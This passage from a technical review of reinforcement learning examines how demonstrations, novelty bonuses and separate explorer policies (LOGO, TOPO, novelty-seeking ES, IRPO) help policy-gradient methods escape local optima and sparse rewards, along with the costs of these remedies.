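Their theory explains less of this success than it seems to. It assumes that, early in training, the demonstrator's actions have an average advantage of at least $\beta > 0$ in every state. The return after the guidance step is then higher than before it by at least

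$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\beta - A_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{demo}})}\Big].$$

Rengarajan and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because a working policy usually performs much better than an untrained one. But in the two-step task where the agent must push right twice, a policy that always pushes left gains nothing by pushing right once and then returning to left. The demonstrator's first action therefore has no advantage, and the assumption fails even though the demonstrator earns the full reward. The guidance step would still help in practice, because it copies both pushes even before the agent has earned any reward from them.

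Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards*, turned demonstrations into a constraint on PPO. The agent must keep its path within a distance $\delta$ of the demonstrated ones. The squared distance between the agent's path and a demonstration is

$$D = S_{\text{agent}} + S_{\text{demo}} - 2\,S_{\text{between}}.$$

Each $S$ is the average similarity between two randomly chosen points: both from the agent's path, both from the demonstration, or one from each. Similarity is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. During training, the agent receives a penalty proportional to $\max(D-\delta, 0)$. PPO can learn from this penalty because it differs between actions where the original reward does not.

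The penalty can also go flat. If each path were a single point and similarity were a Gaussian function of distance, $D$ would be about 0.79 at a distance of one kernel width, 1.98 at three and 1.999 at four, so an agent far from every demonstration would gain almost nothing by moving a little closer. The method works best if the agent's path already overlaps with the demonstrations, as it should when both begin in the same place.

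Wang and colleagues tested TOPO in a 26-by-36 maze where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure worth 200. Plain PPO often learned only to fetch the key. TOPO learned to find the treasure, about as well as PPO+D, another method that uses demonstrations. By Wang and colleagues' description, only the treasure earns a reward, so a policy that stops after fetching the key earns the lowest possible return. The PPO policy they call suboptimal is therefore on a plateau rather than at a peak.

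In two other tasks, a simulated runner earned reward for speed only after moving more than 10 units forward, and a hopper only after moving more than 1 unit. Both also lost reward for using energy, which makes the reward deceptive as well as sparse. TOPO learned faster than PPO and PPO+D and ended with higher returns. Like TOPO, PPO+D had demonstrations, but it stopped improving on the hopper, so good demonstrations are not enough if the algorithm uses them poorly.

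### Rewarding new behavior

A demonstration gives the agent a particular direction, whereas a novelty bonus only pushes it away from what it has done before, but that can be enough to escape a trap. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a simulated humanoid rewarded for walking forward. A three-sided enclosure stood a short distance ahead, so the direct path led into a dead end.

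They used *evolution strategies* (ES), which estimate a gradient by changing the policy's weights instead of sampling different actions. Each update creates $n$ noisy copies of the policy, runs them and moves the weights $\theta$ toward the copies that did well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $f_i$ is that copy's score, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. Plain ES uses the return as the score. A novelty version uses Lehman and Stanley's novelty score, which here depends on where the humanoid finishes. A combined version averages return and novelty, and an adaptive one gives more weight to novelty when progress stops. Each of the three versions that use novelty trained a population of five policies.

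The table shows the median score of the best policy over ten runs. The open-ground task uses a different reward, so its scores can't be compared with those for the trap.

| Method | Open ground | With the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ES | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| Return and novelty | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mix | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

Plain ES got trapped in every run, even though each update used 10,000 noisy copies of the policy. ES does not use a value network, clipping or a KL limit, and it does not need random actions, so none of these can explain the failure. To leave the enclosure, the humanoid must walk backward, which lowers its reward. This makes the trap one of the best candidates for a true local optimum among the robot experiments, though Conti and colleagues did not measure the return surface around the trapped policies.

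The adaptive version also walked into the trap at first, then escaped as the weight on novelty grew. This is good evidence that the reward was keeping it there. The experiment does not show how much the population contributed, because plain ES trained only one policy. When some members of the population got stuck, the novelty score led others around the enclosure. Conti and colleagues left separating the effects of novelty and the population to future work.

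Rewarding differences between policies also helps other algorithms. In *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a humanoid trained with DDPG learned to lean forward for reward until it fell over. With an added term that rewarded differences from earlier policies, the humanoid began the same way but later learned to walk much further without falling. This does not prove that leaning forward was a local optimum, since the added term could instead have sped up slow progress.

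### Letting separate policies explore

Adding an exploration bonus to the reward requires one policy to both explore and earn reward. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a separate policy for each. In a narrow hallway with a modest goal and a better one far away, this method soon found the distant goal, while SAC stayed at the modest one.

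Cho and Tran use separate explorers in a different way in Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO). Their starting point is a bound on the ordinary policy gradient. If the policy earns a positive reward with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\|\nabla J\| \le \frac{\epsilon\,R_{\max}\,\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\kappa$ limits the length of $\nabla\log\pi$. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the gradient is at most $0.0001\,\kappa$. Gaussian policies do not strictly meet the condition on $\kappa$, because $\nabla\log\pi$ has no upper limit for very unlikely actions.

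IRPO replaces this gradient with one measured at policies that have already explored. Each round works as follows.

1. **Copy the base policy** $K$ times and assign each copy its own exploration reward. In the experiments, these rewards drove the copies toward different distant parts of the environment.
2. **Train each explorer** for $N$ updates on its exploration reward alone.
3. **Measure the original reward** that each explorer now earns, and the gradient of its return.
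4. **Carry that gradient back** to the base policy with the chain rule, and take a step within a KL limit of 0.001.

If $\tilde\theta_k$ are the final parameters of explorer $k$, the base policy follows

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k \left(\frac{\partial\tilde\theta_k}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla J(\tilde\theta_k), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{e^{J(\tilde\theta_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{J(\tilde\theta_j)/\tau}}.$$

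The derivative $\partial\tilde\theta_k/\partial\theta$ describes how a change in the base policy would change the explorer after its $N$ updates. The weights $\omega_k$ favor the explorers that earn the most reward, and do so more strongly as the temperature $\tau$ falls.

The base policy therefore becomes a good place to start exploring from, though it may perform poorly itself. Cho and Tran illustrate this with a return of $-\|\theta\|^2$, which is highest at $(0,0)$, and an exploration reward that is highest at $(0,-2)$. With five exploratory updates and a learning rate of 0.1, the base policy would settle near $(0, 4.1)$. Its return there is about −17, but five updates toward $(0,-2)$ take the explorer to $(0,0)$. For this reason, IRPO keeps the best explorer as its final policy.

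Cho and Tran compared IRPO with TRPO, PPO and three exploration methods on nine sparse-reward tasks, using ten random seeds. The tasks were three grid mazes, two mazes for a rolling ball, three for a four-legged ant and one reaching task for a robot arm. IRPO had the best final performance on seven tasks, and one or two other methods matched it on the other two. TRPO did poorly on most tasks, with or without noise in its weights, except the two simpler ant mazes.

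The most informative comparison is with a hierarchical method that used the same exploration rewards. It trained a separate policy on each reward, then learned when to switch between the policies. It learned nothing on the reaching task, while IRPO did well, so the exploration rewards alone cannot explain IRPO's success there.

Replacing the exploration rewards with random ones lowered IRPO's performance in a grid maze but made little difference on average in one of the ball mazes. As in Achiam and Sastry's control on MountainCar, almost any consistent push can be enough to free a policy on an easier task. IRPO performed poorly with two exploratory updates instead of five, while ten updates needed more data and didn't improve the final result.

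IRPO still depends on at least one explorer finding a reward. If none does, the explorers' gradients contain no more information than the ordinary one. Cho and Tran tried switching to the ordinary gradient once the base policy began to earn reward, but this reduced performance. They suggest the two gradients belong to differently shaped surfaces. This fits the example above, where the base policy settles far from the best return.

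### When a bonus helps the objective, and when it helps the estimate

A bonus can remove a trap from the objective, or it can make the gradient easier to estimate where there was never a trap. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, define conditions for each case. Suppose the agent trains on $L = J + J_{\text{bonus}}$. Two of their criteria concern the shape of $L$:

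- **Coherence:** the policy that maximizes $L$ earns a return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.
- **Pseudoconcavity:** $L$ has a single peak and no other stationary point.

If both conditions hold, climbing $L$ leads to a nearly optimal policy, but the conditions tend to conflict. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it also preserves the bad peaks. A bonus that removes a bad peak must change the objective, so it may also move the best peak.

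Bolland and colleagues demonstrated the conflict with a car that starts on the higher of two valley floors and earns more on the lower one. The return has a local optimum. Adding a bonus for visiting many positions, with a weight of 0.1, left a single peak, where the policy's return was within 1 of the best. A larger weight also gave a single peak, but the policy there earned less.

The other two criteria concern the estimated gradient $\hat d$ that the algorithm follows:

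- **Efficiency:** a small step along $\hat d$ raises $L$ with probability at least $\delta$, for almost every policy in the region of interest.
- **Attraction:** in a region around the peak of $L$ that also contains the peak of the bonus, a small step along $\hat d$ raises the original return with probability at least $\delta$.

Attraction matters because a bonus is often much easier to maximize than the original return. Training may move the policy toward the maximum of the bonus, so the policy needs a good chance of encountering the reward along the way.

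Their second example has no trap. An agent moves along a corridor of 15 tiles and earns 100 at the far end. Its policy has one parameter, the probability of choosing right, and the return rises steadily with it. Each action has only a 30% chance of moving the agent, and each gradient estimate uses a batch of eight episodes of 100 steps. By a rough calculation, an agent that chooses right 25% of the time would find the reward in fewer than one batch in 50,000, and every other batch would give a gradient estimate of zero. Bonuses for random actions or for visiting many tiles made a gradient step much more likely to improve the policy, without changing which policy was best.

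Bolland and colleagues also trained neural networks in small grid mazes, with five runs per condition. In one version, every movement gave a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gave 1,000. On two layouts, the bonuses lowered the final return. On the others, training without a bonus often produced an agent that stood still. Both bonuses prevented this, but agents given the bonus for random actions tended to end up choosing actions uniformly at random.

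Without the movement cost, all the objectives worked on most layouts, but on two layouts only the bonus for visiting many positions produced a good policy. During training with this bonus, the share of updates that improved the return was low at first and rose later, as one would expect if the bonus first led the agent to the reward and the reward then guided learning.

These criteria separate two explanations that a learning curve cannot tell apart. They are hard to use in advance, though, because checking coherence requires knowing the best policy, and checking the gradient requires many repeated estimates. Bolland and colleagues could calculate the criteria across the whole parameter space only in the small examples.

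More flexible policies have not yet made bonuses unnecessary. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) compares a new kind of generative policy with other methods in four sparse-reward ant mazes, but every method trained with a novelty bonus. The results therefore do not show whether a flexible policy could find the goal without one.

### What the remedies cost

An extra reward meant to keep a policy from getting stuck can cause it to get stuck. When Florensa and colleagues added a penalty for distance from the goal in the key task, performance fell considerably, because the arm has to turn the key as well as bring it close.

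They also tested a method in which a second policy earns reward for proposing start states that the first cannot yet handle. The second policy also got stuck. If the first policy improved too quickly, the second earned nothing for its proposals and had no signal for finding harder start states. In a simple maze, the first policy never learned to reach the goal from more than about 40% of the start states.

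Rewarding novelty lowers performance when there is no trap to escape. In the humanoid task on open ground, searching for novelty alone reduced the median score by about a quarter. Conti and colleagues had seen plain ES stop improving early on five of 12 Atari games. Combining return and novelty gave higher scores on all five, though the gains on *Beam Rider* and *Freeway* were tiny. It gave lower scores on six of the other seven, and on the seventh, *Montezuma's Revenge*, every version scored zero.

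The adaptive mix avoids much of this drawback but can adjust too slowly. In *Seaquest*, plain ES learned never to surface for air and had a median score of 960. The adaptive version got the same score because it changed its weights only every 50 updates in a run of 200. When it changed them every 10 updates, it did as well as the fixed combination, which scored 2,329.7.

A novelty score also needs a measure of behavior. Final position works well for walking around an enclosure but ignores differences in balance or energy use. For Atari, Conti and colleagues compared the contents of the game's memory, which includes many details irrelevant to playing well. In the two barrier tasks of *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, neither combining return and novelty nor using TRPO with noisy weights reached the goal in both, but a method that compared policies in a different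 way did.

Seeking novelty can make a reward harder to find, even when novelty is measured well. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies* includes a task with a tiny goal close to the start, which random movements find more easily than a policy that quickly moves away to reach new states.

Demonstrations can tie a policy to a poor example. LOGO reduces its guidance over time, but once the demonstrator is no longer better than the policy, LOGO's guarantee allows the guidance to lower the return by up to $3R_{\max}\delta_k/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta_k$ is the current limit on guidance. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, that is $300\,R_{\max}$, three times the highest possible return, so the guarantee offers no protection until the guidance is very weak. TOPO can replace its worst demonstration whenever the agent finds a better path, but a tight limit on the agent's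 distance from the old demonstrations makes finding one less likely.
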